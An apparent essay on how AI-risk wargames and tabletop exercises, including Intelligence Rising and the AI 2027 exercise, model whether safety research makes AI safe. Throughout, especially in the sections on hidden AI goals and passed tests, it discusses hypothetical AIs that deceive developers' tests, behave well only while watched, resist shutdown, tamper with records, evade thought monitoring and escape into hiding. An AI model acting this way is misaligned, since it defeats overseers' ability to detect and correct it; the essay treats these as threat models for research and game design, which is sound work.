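Teams can also leave much of the list until late in the game. Companies pursuing radically transformative AI commonly put most of their talent into capabilities, then rush to research the missing safety technologies just before deployment. Whether this is a good strategy depends on the unpublished odds.

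Suppose a company has six units of talent and is missing two safety technologies, each of which needs one success. It puts three dice on each. With one turn before deployment, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing both. With two turns, its chance is 92 per cent if it moves all its dice to whichever technology is still missing after the first turn.

This example adds a safety roll with invented odds. A system with no missing safety technologies has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and each missing technology lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. Without any more safety work, the company's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. One turn of work raises this to 84 per cent on average, and a second turn raises it only to 89 per cent, so the company loses very little by leaving safety work until the last turn.

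If the facilitator instead rules that a system with any technology missing is certain to be unsafe, the company's chance is zero without more work, 45 per cent after one turn and 83 per cent after two. The second turn now adds 38 percentage points instead of 5, so leaving safety until the last turn is reckless. The two cases differ only in the final roll, the part of the rules that players know least about.

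The designers doubt that catching up late on safety would work in reality. *Strategic Insights* argues that companies may not see one another's safety research, may lack the skill to apply it, or may not have time to adapt it to a system it wasn't meant for. It concludes that coordination on safety research probably can't wait until the last moment. A rule closer to this view would give less credit for safety technologies completed just before deployment, or require a team to spend a turn adapting each one to its own system.

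A chance of failure normally remains even when the teams cooperate fully. To test an agreement, the facilitator can use an optional defection check, asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. According to *Strategic Insights*, the game typically still ends with a dice roll even if everybody complies and development slows until the teams can verify safety with very high confidence.

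The designers justify this roll by the difficulty of governing AI across the world and of finding robust ways to make it safe. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt, but because a single roll covers both, players who end up with an unsafe system can't tell whether the weakness was in their treaty or their safety technologies. Two separate rolls would show which it was.

The remaining risk partly offsets the neatness of the list, because it can stand for problems that nobody thought to put on the tree. How well it does this depends on its size. If a completed list leaves a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the game represents alignment as nearly solved once players have done the known work, whereas a 40 per cent chance implies that most of the difficulty lies in problems the players had no way to research.

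## Free-form role-play, where the facilitator decides whether the AI is safe

The role-plays that came before Intelligence Rising had no safety technologies to research and no set roll at the end. A player running an AI company said what she would do to make its system safe, and the facilitator decided whether it worked.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin tried the first of these role-plays in July 2017. Avin and colleagues developed the format over the next two years, and by late 2019 they had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Only a few used the structured rules that became Intelligence Rising.

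Players chose their own roles, mostly in governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn the players negotiated, then took private and public actions, and the facilitator told them how the world had changed. They could attempt anything they had time for. Avin and colleagues wanted actions to be realistic but not too cautious, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

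The results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how AI, companies and governments behave, which Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". The facilitators followed research on AI and AI strategy to keep those beliefs well informed. They sometimes used a random number generator to help settle an outcome.

### An AI that might be safe

In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income keeping the population mostly content, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Several sources had told the *New York Times* that somebody had developed AGI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

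These figures are the opinions of people inside the story, who disagree and can't check who is right. Suppose a company values a safe AGI at 1, a disaster at 0 and shelving the system at 0.5. Deploying is worth 0.25 if the company believes the most pessimistic source, so it should shelve the system, but 0.75 if it believes the most optimistic one, so it should deploy.

A real government could easily receive conflicting advice like this, so the ending is more realistic than a dice roll that settles the question for everyone. But a player who wants to know whether her safety spending worked would have to ask in the debrief, and the answer would again come from the facilitator's world model.

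### One safety programme, three rulings

Suppose a player whose company is close to building AGI announces that the company will delay the release by a year. During that year, an older AI that the company trusts will check everything the new one does, and 200 researchers will look inside the new one for signs of unintended goals.

The facilitator first considers whether the company can carry out the programme. It may not have 200 suitable researchers, or a rival may be only six months behind. If the programme is feasible, she decides how likely it is to produce a safe system. She can choose the result that seems most plausible, or set a probability and draw a random number from 1 to 100. If the probability is 75 per cent, any number up to 75 means the AI is safe. She then tells the players what happened, but may hold back part of the truth. For example, she might say "Your researchers found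 nothing wrong" whether the system is safe or a dangerous one has fooled them.

The second step is where the facilitator's view of alignment difficulty comes in. One who thinks alignment is easy may believe that ordinary training usually gives an AI the intended goals, and that testing catches most of the exceptions. One who thinks it is hard may believe that a very capable AI would behave well while watched, and that an older, weaker AI would miss the signs. A third might think the danger is serious but that a year of careful checking would find most of it. They might give these invented odds:

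| Facilitator's view of alignment | Chance of a safe AI without the programme | Chance with the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 97% |
| In between | 40% | 75% |
| Hard | 5% | 10% |

Suppose all three facilitators draw the number 60. The first rules that the AI is safe and the third rules that it is unsafe, and both would have ruled the same way without the programme. Only the second facilitator's ruling depends on what the player did.

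Depending on the facilitator, a player who makes the same decision and has the same luck may therefore learn that her year of safety work was unnecessary, that it saved the world, or that it was hopeless. A facilitator who thinks alignment is hard also gives players a strong reason not to build the system at all.

### The same people designed, ran and analysed the games

Intelligence Rising's later rules still left room for such differences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* acknowledges that facilitators varied slightly, including in how they resolved "the degree of safety of an advanced AI system". The facilitators shared lessons from their games, which probably made their rulings more alike. This sharing also means that they did not independently reach the conclusions they agree on about what the games show.

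Three people ran all 43 games in the analysis, and Avin facilitated 20 of them, sometimes with a colleague. All three had helped create the game, and they later wrote the analysis with Alexander Saeri. They list this among the study's limitations and say it pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

Because the facilitator decides whether the AI is safe, her beliefs can influence the findings. *Strategic Insights* concludes, for example, that good futures almost always require coordination between competitors. A facilitator who already believes this may give a joint safety programme better odds than one run by a single company. Joint programmes would then succeed more often, and she would remember a pattern that her own rulings helped to create. The conclusion may well be right, but the 43 games are weaker evidence for it than 43 independent trials would be.

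Saeri, who had not facilitated the games, led the exercise in which the facilitators gathered their conclusions, and each facilitator first made a list alone. This limited their influence on one another at that stage, but it could not correct rulings they had made during play. The facilitators had filled in the project's record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so it would be hard to compare how they had judged similar safety programmes. The paper encourages other teams to develop and run their own AI role-plays so that people can compare the results. The finding would be much stronger if facilitators with different views of alignment saw the same pattern.

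### Judgment and fixed rules

Military wargamers have argued for two centuries about how much to leave to the facilitator's judgment. The Prussian army's early wargame, *Kriegsspiel*, had burdensome rules for working out each move's result. Its successor, "Free *Kriegsspiel*", let the game director decide from experience instead of using charts and tables. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) reports that wargaming spread to other countries after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, and that this freer approach became more popular. Some complained that they had nobody who knew how to run such a game properly.

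The best reason to rely on a facilitator's judgment is that players have ideas the designer did not foresee. Suppose two rival companies agree to exchange their systems, and each spends six months trying to make the other's misbehave before either is released. If the technology tree doesn't include this kind of testing, a strict reading of the rules gives them nothing for it. A facilitator can decide that the tests would expose faults the original developers had missed, and raise the odds that the systems are safe. Avin and colleagues found that even in their structured game, some players liked to work around the research rules by inventing products and founding organisations.

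*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a related argument that Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, made at a US Naval War College forum. He recommended debate between experts for exploratory topics, where nobody knows what numbers to put into a model, and alignment fits that description well.

But the lack of knowledge that makes a rule hard to write also makes an expert's judgment unreliable. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that common methods of adjudication break down on new problems for which people have little experience or data. He blames this partly on the mistaken belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers rather than dominant players. Adjudicators are especially dominant in a free-form AI game, where a company player can propose a safety programme but the facilitator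 decides whether humanity survives.

Pete Pellegrino, who led wargame adjudication at the Naval War College, pointed out at the same forum that expert judgment also follows rules, but these are in the expert's head and vary with the expert's experience. He doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea, because officers with long careers had practised only in peacetime. Nobody has aligned a superhuman AI, so the facilitator of an AI game has less experience to draw on than those officers.

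Fixed rules have the advantage of consistency. If four units of safety work give a 60 per cent chance in one game, they give the same chance in the next, so a researcher can compare what the players did. Players can also read the rule and object to it. In the Naval War College's Halsey games, which explore possible conflicts at sea, all teams have equal access to most of the tables that determine combat results. The designers derive those tables from sources such as real operations, exercises and weapons tests.

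A table of alignment outcomes would apply one designer's guess to everyone, whereas free adjudication lets each facilitator make a new guess for each programme. The designer's guess is no more likely to be right, but people can see it and argue about it before the game starts.

The better choice depends on the game's purpose. Games at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory need only plausible outcomes when they are meant to discover ideas, but much more detailed adjudication when they are meant to test something. By that standard, free judgment suited the early role-plays, in which Avin and colleagues were trying out the method and letting players explore questions that interested them. Free judgment would be a poor way to test whether assigning 40 per cent of a company's staff to safety is better than assigning 20 per cent.

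A facilitator can also make her assumptions visible while remaining free to credit new ideas. Before drawing a number, she could write down the chance that the AI is safe with and without the safety programme, and a sentence explaining the difference. In the debrief, players could then see that she thought the programme added, for example, 35 percentage points, and challenge her reasons. Avin and colleagues already ask players to record disagreements with rulings, partly to expose the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, and written estimates would give players something specific to dispute.

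### Sharing the decision

A game can also divide the judgment among several people. In a matrix game, participants typically argue about whether an action would succeed, and the result depends on their arguments. Jeff Appleget and Jeff Kline of the Naval Postgraduate School told the forum that such games can decide whether it succeeds by consensus, an umpire's ruling, averaged probabilities or a vote.

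How the facilitators' opinions are combined can matter as much as the opinions themselves. In the earlier example, three facilitators gave the safety programme odds of 97, 75 and 10 per cent. Averaging gives about 61 per cent. A vote on whether the AI is safe would go two to one in favour, so the game would treat the system as certainly safe, and the pessimist's estimate would not affect the result. An umpire could choose any of the three figures. If the facilitators had to reach consensus, the most persuasive one might win, whether or not she knew the most about alignment.

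Averaging also hides disagreement. An average of 61 per cent could come from three people who all thought the odds were roughly even, or from three with completely different views of the problem. Players would learn more from hearing all three numbers.

Another possibility is a "white cell", one or more people whose only role is to adjudicate. *Strategic Insights* notes that a white cell can help when a game needs objectivity or when players might distrust the facilitator. In the Naval War College's large games, experts in a separate adjudication cell debate the results and report them to the players. Pellegrino said the players are usually unhappy with the results because they are experts too and expected something else. In an AI game, a company player who works on alignment might similarly object to a ruling that her method had failed.

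This arrangement takes a lot of people and time. One large Naval War College game produced an average of 683 orders per move, and adjudicators there may have only two hours for each move. A three-person role-play is too small to justify that many staff. Even much larger AI games may rely on a game master. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* reports that *The Endgame*, which had about 40 players, used one.

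Adding adjudicators also does little to reduce bias if they all hold the same opinion. Existing Intelligence Rising facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks, which the authors say limited diversity. Three adjudicators who all think alignment is hard will mostly confirm one another's rulings. Two people who are known to disagree would be more useful for a safety ruling.

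### Language models as adjudicators

Large language models can now do some of this work. Earlier attempts to automate wargames focused mainly on those with a fixed set of moves, because computers struggled to interpret plans written in ordinary language. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system in which language models, humans or both can carry out every stage of a text-based game. One of its trial games was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Snow Globe project on which the CIA worked with the technology investor In-Q-Tel.

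The US Army War College tried a more limited arrangement in a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, War Room, 2025) explains that instructors gave a language model the scenario, course material and both teams' plans. The model looked for points where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. In large-scale combat, the instructors decided the result and the model supplied details such as each major unit's losses.

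In this first trial, the instructors did not tell the model how to judge the plans. It chose three criteria itself: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and its use of allies. These criteria happened to match the course quite well. The model also invented some facts, which the instructors had to correct. Spahr and colleagues considered the trial a success, but they did not report testing whether the model's rulings changed when it judged the same plans repeatedly.

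Correcting a model would be harder in a game about alignment than in a military one, where an instructor can look up how far an aircraft carrier travels in 72 hours. There is nowhere to look up whether an older AI would notice that a newer one was deceiving it, so the instructor would struggle to tell a confident mistake from a reasonable opinion.

In Contrary Research's five-team game about the AI race, an AI game master processes every team's actions and narrates what happens next. According to the rules, there are no dice and no luck, and results depend on the quality of each team's strategy, its negotiating and how well it anticipates the others. But luck is difficult to eliminate because language models' output is usually partly random, so the same safety programme may succeed in one game and fail in another. A team could also do better because it described its programme more persuasively,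 which is a risk with human facilitators too.

A designer could check for this with fairly little effort. She could submit the same safety programme 100 times and record the model's odds each time. If they range from 20 to 90 per cent, much of the result is luck. She could then reword the programme without changing its substance, or give it to a Chinese company instead of an American one, and see whether the odds move. Even if the odds were consistent across all these tests, they could still be wrong about alignment every time.

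More technology does not necessarily make a game more rigorous, as wargamers at the Naval War College argue in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* also expects human adjudicators to remain necessary, though with better tools.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, hopes to make an online version of its tabletop exercise that would not need human facilitators, since language models could play the other characters. Its 2025 announcement, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, asks for a developer and sets a goal of eventually reaching millions of players. It does not explain how the game would determine whether an AI was safe.

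A human facilitator who thinks alignment is easy affects only the groups she runs, but a language model in the same role could give millions of people that impression. Its rulings would depend on its training data and on choices made by the company that trained it. A designer could avoid relying on the model's judgment of how hard alignment is by setting the difficulty at the start of each game and stating in the model's instructions how that difficulty affects different kinds of safety work.

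## Exercises in which the AI's goals are hidden from its developer

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one participant plays the AI. Dice rolled at the start determine the AI's goals, and the participants playing its developers have to decide how far to trust it without seeing those goals. A misaligned AI can stay in play for hours, making plans and giving advice, whereas in Intelligence Rising an unsafe system ends the story as soon as the final roll fails.

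### The AI 2027 tabletop exercise

The *AI 2027* scenario forecasts that AI will become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and that superhuman AI will exist by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity. In the exercise, a group explores other ways the story might go. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the project has run it more than 30 times. Each session takes about four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

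Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is even close to a robust prediction. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for a session run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, gives a start date of January 2028 instead. The roles in that session are the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and a leading AI company, which has both a leadership and a safety team.

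In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. About a dozen people took part. One played the US President, another played a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and Adler's AI became more capable as the game went on.

The AI's player was first told to roll dice for its starting values, and the roll went badly for humanity. The AI wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity.

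An AI whose goals conflict with its developer's only when somebody threatens to shut it down or replace it could do excellent work for months. A company that checked only the quality of that work would find nothing wrong. A credible threat to switch the AI off would be the most informative test, but also the one most likely to provoke it.

In *AI #92*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a session at a conference in November 2024 in which he played the head of OpenAI. His group reached a good ending, but he attributed this to the opening roll, which had given the AIs goals close to true morality. He thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a scenario and would have led to a bad ending one way or another. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but he judged it too loose to work and expected that the AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

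### What the developer players can do

Mowshowitz spent about as much effort on safety as he thought the head of the real company would. He gave the alignment team what it insisted on and took its worries seriously. At one point his side tried to raise the subject with the President, but the player in that role was distracted by geopolitics and didn't respond.

Nothing in his account suggests that these efforts changed the AIs' goals. But he describes the bad case as one in which the AIs turn out misaligned after "some alignment efforts but not extraordinary efforts", which suggests that the opening roll already accounts for ordinary safety work and that a much larger programme might have made a difference.

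In Intelligence Rising, the roll comes after the safety research, but in Adler's game it came first. Money that a company spends on safety after the roll can't affect the result. It can help only if the facilitator lets it change the AI's goals, reveal them, or limit what the AI can do.

Players try to uncover the AI's hidden goals. In one game, the AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American companies' tests missed its power-seeking because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

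A persuasive AI can also exploit its developers' attempts to correct it. Suppose a company trains its AI to follow a written list of principles and asks the AI how to improve the list. If the AI is convincing enough, the company may rewrite the principles to match the goals the AI already had, and then conclude that the training has worked well.

Adler knew the AI's goals because he rolled the dice himself. He doesn't report whether the other participants could see the result. In the Montréal version, participants must act as their characters would, given what those characters know, so the player who heads the company should act as if she doesn't know the AI's goals, even if she has glimpsed the dice.

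The facilitator decides most of what happens next. In Montréal the facilitator is called "Reality" and plays the rest of the world, decides contested actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. A participant in one AI Futures game, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies but felt the game master only had time for quick improvised rulings.

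Sometimes the players judge the ending themselves. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI rebelled openly. The players shut down every AI server in the world, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and that they had therefore lost.

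By the time they acted, those players were certain that the AI was misaligned, but they lost because they had found out too late to contain it. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have been able to compete with it.

Much of the payoff rule is not public. The project's website has a form for people who want to run the exercise, but not the rules. Neither the website nor Adler's and Mowshowitz's accounts give the possible sets of values or the odds of each. They also don't explain how the facilitator decides whether a test exposes a misaligned AI, or whether retraining can change its goals partway through. A commenter on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* found very little about the mechanics in the project's summary and asked for a write-up.

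The project reports that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned. That would be true whether the AI was misaligned in one game in six or five in six, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how difficult the exercise assumes alignment to be.

### Difficulty as an author's setting

A written scenario also requires an assumption about how hard alignment is, which its author can simply choose. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) came out of a research training programme whose participants worked with the project's team. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. The leading company, OpenBrain, now has close American competitors, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. The scenario also lists smaller changes, including that "alignment is slightly easier".

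The scenario doesn't put a number on "slightly", but it illustrates the word with a story in which moderate safety efforts get results. NeuroMorph, one of the rival companies, discovers that its AI has been cheating on its training tasks in ways that are increasingly hard to notice. The company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, and has particular success with probes that look for signs of deception inside the AI. Another company, Elaris, uses NeuroMorph's research to train a more efficient AI without the bad behaviour its own earlier attempts had produced.

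After another round of training, NeuroMorph's next AI seems better, but the company can't rule out that its misalignment has only become more subtle. Diagrams in the scenario show the reader, but not the characters, each AI's true alignment as a colour, from yellow-green for "mostly aligned" to deep red for an AI that deliberately works against its developers.

By the time OpenBrain's researchers gather evidence against Agent-4, more training might not help. The US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The official report concludes that if either AI is working against its developers, it could probably protect its goals from further training. The developers would have to shut it down and train a new one by different methods.

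The payoff of safety research therefore depends on when a company does it. Training can improve an early, weaker AI, but the same training might do nothing to Agent-4, however much OpenBrain spends, because Agent-4 understands what the training is for. A tabletop designer could copy this by letting safety work change the AI player's goals in the first few rounds and only uncover them after that.

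### Summoning a greater player

In August 2021, well before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, proposed a game in which a player's safety research changes the odds that an AI is aligned but never reveals whether it is. In his forum post *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, he calls the game "Summon Greater Player" and imagines it as a mod for *StarCraft*, a science-fiction strategy game in which players build bases and armies to destroy one another.

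Two to six players of similar skill start an ordinary match, in which each tries to beat all the others. They can also construct two new buildings.

A supercomputer lets its owner summon another human player from those waiting online for a game. The summoned player comes from a higher skill level and at first controls only the supercomputer. A summoned player who loses their last supercomputer is out of the game.

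Each newcomer is either aligned or unaligned, and only the newcomer learns which. An aligned newcomer wins if the person who summoned them wins, while an unaligned one wins only if everyone else loses. The chance that a newcomer is unaligned is high by default and falls with each alignment research centre the summoner owns when the newcomer arrives.

Because players can give units and buildings to one another, a player may be tempted to summon somebody better than herself, hand over part of her army, and threaten to destroy the supercomputer if the newcomer doesn't help. If this works, her side gains a second, more skilful commander. She can even skip the research centres if she thinks tanks around the supercomputer will keep the newcomer obedient.

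Her control is weaker than it looks, because a newcomer who has worker units can build more supercomputers, and then destroying the original achieves nothing. If she withholds workers, the newcomer is much less useful. Her enemies can also secretly give the newcomer workers or a supercomputer.

Some invented numbers show why building can still be tempting. Suppose four equally good players each have a 25 per cent chance of winning. Summoning an aligned newcomer raises a player's chance to 70 per cent, and summoning an unaligned one cuts it to 5 per cent. With no research centres, a newcomer has an 80 per cent chance of being unaligned, and each centre cuts the remaining chance by a quarter.

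With no centres, summoning gives her an 18 per cent chance of winning (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5), so she should refrain. One centre lowers the chance of an unaligned newcomer to 60 per cent. Summoning now gives her a 31 per cent chance of winning, so she should do it, even though the newcomer will probably be her enemy. As with Alphabet in the Singapore Agreement game, safety research has made a dangerous action more attractive.

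A player who is already losing needs even less incentive to summon. If her chance of winning is 10 per cent, and an aligned newcomer would raise it only to 50, summoning with no centres still gives her 14 per cent.

These calculations assume that losing to an unaligned newcomer is no worse than losing to another original player. Kokotajlo pointed out that in reality, almost any human group winning would be much better than an unaligned AI winning. He thought a more accurate version would let all the original players win if at least one built an aligned AI, but he considered that boring.

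This assumption has a large effect. Suppose a player values her own victory at 1, another original player's at 0.8 and an unaligned newcomer's at 0. Suppose also that an unaligned newcomer wins half the time and an original player wins otherwise. Summoning no one is then worth 0.85, while summoning with one research centre is worth only about 0.62. Each centre has the same payoff as before, but a player who cares who else wins needs six of them, instead of one, before summoning becomes the better choice.

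### What a passed test is worth

A player who has summoned a newcomer will want to know which kind they are, and a company that has trained a new AI will want to know the same about the AI.

Suppose a company believes there is a 50 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned, and tests it. An aligned AI passes 95 per cent of the time and occasionally fails through an innocent mistake. A pass is more reassuring the less often a misaligned AI would pass too.

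Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If m is the chance of misalignment before the test, f the chance that a misaligned AI passes and a the chance that an aligned AI passes, then

P(misaligned, given a pass) = mf / (mf + (1 − m)a)

If a misaligned AI passes the test 90 per cent of the time, the chance of misalignment after a pass is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49 per cent, so the company learns almost nothing from the result. If a misaligned AI passes only 30 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 24 per cent.

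The AI is the same whichever test the company uses, so research that turns the weak test into the strong one improves only the company's knowledge. Research into better training can change how many AIs come out misaligned in the first place.

If 200 companies were in this position, 100 of their AIs would be misaligned with existing training, but only 40 with better training. Each company that runs a test would release its AI only if the AI passed.

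| What the companies do | Aligned AIs released | Misaligned AIs released | AIs held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing training, no test | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Existing training, weak test | 95 | 90 | 15 |
| Existing training, strong test | 95 | 30 | 75 |
| Better training, no test | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Better training, strong test | 152 | 12 | 36 |

The strong test prevents slightly more disasters than better training does, with 30 misaligned releases instead of 40. But it requires 75 companies to hold back their AIs, and a company in a close race may refuse. If all 75 release their AIs anyway, all 100 misaligned AIs get out and the test has achieved nothing. Better training helps even when a company would release its AI regardless of the test result.

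The value of detecting misalignment depends on what the company can do about it. The company might have time to train a replacement, an older AI it can keep using, or a government that will stop its rivals too. Mowshowitz's game gave him a stronger sense of how hard it would be to hold back. He concluded that companies will delegate to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because those that don't will lose to those that do.

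A game that gives players one total for "safety research" hides the difference between testing and improving training. A company might put all its safety staff on either one and get the same score. With two totals, a player would have to choose between them, and her choice would depend on whether she expected to be able to stop.

The two kinds of research can also interfere with each other. Suppose every company whose AI fails the strong test retrains it until it passes. This works if the retraining gives the AI the right goals. If it only teaches the AI how to pass, then all 200 AIs pass whether or not their goals are right, and the chance of misalignment is back at 50 per cent. NeuroMorph worries that this has happened with its retrained AI, and a player in its position would need a second test that she had never used in training.

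Passing the weak test ten times would lower the chance of misalignment to about 37 per cent if each result were independent of the others. But an AI that has worked out how to pass once will probably pass every time, so the true figure could stay close to 49 per cent.

Kokotajlo's *StarCraft* proposal has a related problem. The summoner can watch how the newcomer behaves, but she has threatened to eliminate any newcomer that doesn't help. A sensible unaligned newcomer will therefore fight loyally until it is strong enough to ignore the threat. The threat keeps her safe for a while, but it makes the newcomer's good behaviour useless as evidence of alignment.

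### The person playing the AI

When a game represents alignment as a hidden allegiance, an AI is either aligned or not. A newcomer in "Summon Greater Player" either is on the summoner's side or wants everyone else to lose. The game can't represent an AI that is mostly honest but exaggerates its results, or one that pursues the right goals slightly too zealously.

The AI 2027 exercise allows more variety in the AI's goals. Adler's AI, for example, had ordinary, decent goals with one dangerous exception. But the group still has to judge at the end whether humanity kept control, and partial misalignment tends to become total once one AI is powerful enough to decide everything.

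Knowing that an AI is aligned also doesn't settle whom it is aligned with. According to the description of Win-Win's interview with Kokotajlo, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, many of his wargames end with one person taking over the world. A company's alignment research could succeed completely and still help produce that ending if the AI reliably does what the head of the company wants.

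A human player also brings an ability to deceive. Someone who draws a misaligned role immediately understands her goals, the need to hide them, and what a test is meant to detect. A real AI might have confused or inconsistent goals and reveal its misalignment long before it could do serious harm. In the test's notation, giving the role to a clever person sets f close to a from the first round. A facilitator could start with an AI that knows little about its own situation and forbid its player to plan more than one turn ahead, then lift the restriction as the AI becomes more capable.

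How dangerous the AI seems also depends on the skill of the person playing it. Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. If an unimaginative person plays the misaligned AI, the developer players may win easily and conclude that their precautions were sound.

This has probably happened in the project's games. A critic of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4 didn't plant a backdoor into the company's network, or let a competitor steal a copy of it, before its developers could restrict it. A co-author replied that nobody had tried any of this in the group's wargames, perhaps through lack of imagination, and called it the best objection the group had received so far. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, which gives it an ally.

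The players in Washington instead assumed that the AI in hiding would find a way to win, possibly by a method none of them would think of. With this assumption, the result is no longer limited by one person's imagination, but it depends on the group's beliefs about superintelligence, just as a facilitator's ruling depends on the facilitator's beliefs.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post offers a better answer in its other game idea, a role-playing game in which all the players play AIs trying to take over the world and the game master plays everyone else. The players can pause at any time to discuss what to do, which represents how fast an AI thinks. As they become more intelligent, they earn tokens that let them undo an action that went wrong, as if they had foreseen the result and never tried it.

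A facilitator could adapt the tokens for the AI 2027 exercise by letting the AI player spend one to retry a failed attempt. If an attempt to deceive the safety team has a 50 per cent chance of success, one token raises the player's overall chance to 75 per cent, and three raise it to about 94 per cent. The facilitator could then give out more tokens each round to make the AI more dangerous by a known amount, regardless of the player's skill.

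In the same game idea, human overseers may be monitoring the AIs' thoughts. If they are, a player who says certain taboo words aloud raises the alarm, and the list of these words grows over time. A safety team in the AI 2027 exercise could spend resources to add words to such a list, and the AI player would have to plan around them. Safety research would then make deception visibly harder, and the facilitator would not have to judge whether a particular test would have worked.

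"Summon Greater Player" handles skill more simply, because online games already rate their players and the newcomer really is better than the person who summoned them. A designer could widen the skill gap to represent a more capable AI. But even the best *StarCraft* player is human and has to follow the same rules as everyone else, while a superintelligence might find options that nobody thought to put in the rules.

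## What evidence there is on the real payoff of safety research

A designer who wants to set realistic odds that safety research will succeed can ask experts how hard alignment is, or look at what the research has achieved on existing AI systems. The experts disagree too widely to give her one number, and existing systems are much weaker than the most advanced ones in her game.

### How far apart the experts are

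Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic one, methods available in 2023, such as training a model on people's judgments of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

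Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. In the other two, the chance of a safe outcome, p, hardly depends on safety effort, x. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best until very powerful systems exist, so a game designer can't rule out a world where alignment is hard just because today's AI behaves well.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the range more finely, according to which methods would suffice to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world.

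| Level | What would be enough |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary training, without harmful instructions |
| 2–3 | Human feedback on the AI's behaviour, then AI feedback as well |
| 4–5 | AI help for human overseers, then AI research into better oversight |
| 6–7 | Tools that examine the AI's internal processes, then experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8–9 | A theory worked out in advance, then a replacement for today's kind of AI |
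| 10 | Nothing |

On this scale, the kind of work matters as well as the amount. If the world is at level 6, a company that spends its whole safety budget on level 3 methods still has an unsafe system. Martin points out that such methods can even do harm, because they may hide misbehaviour while making the AI more useful and easier to sell. In a hard world, the wrong kind of safety work could therefore lower p, whereas the safety centres in the *Civilization V* mod always help.

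Martin's levels only put the methods in order, and he suspected big jumps in difficulty after levels 5 and 7, so a ten-sided die would be a poor way for a designer to pick the level. It would also give "impossible" a 10 per cent chance merely because it has its own row.

More recent statements are just as far apart. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He borrows a comparison from Chris Olah, in which aligning AI might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the problem is about as hard as the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed.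 He doesn't think the evidence has ruled out a problem as hard as Apollo.

Early in 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

- 5 to 10 per cent for the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text
- 10 to 15 per cent for later training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character
- 20 to 25 per cent for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which can reward an AI for gathering money and power.

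By November 2025 he had lowered the first figure to between 1 and 5 per cent, because much larger models had still not shown the problem. He remained most concerned about training on long tasks, which developers had done little of so far.

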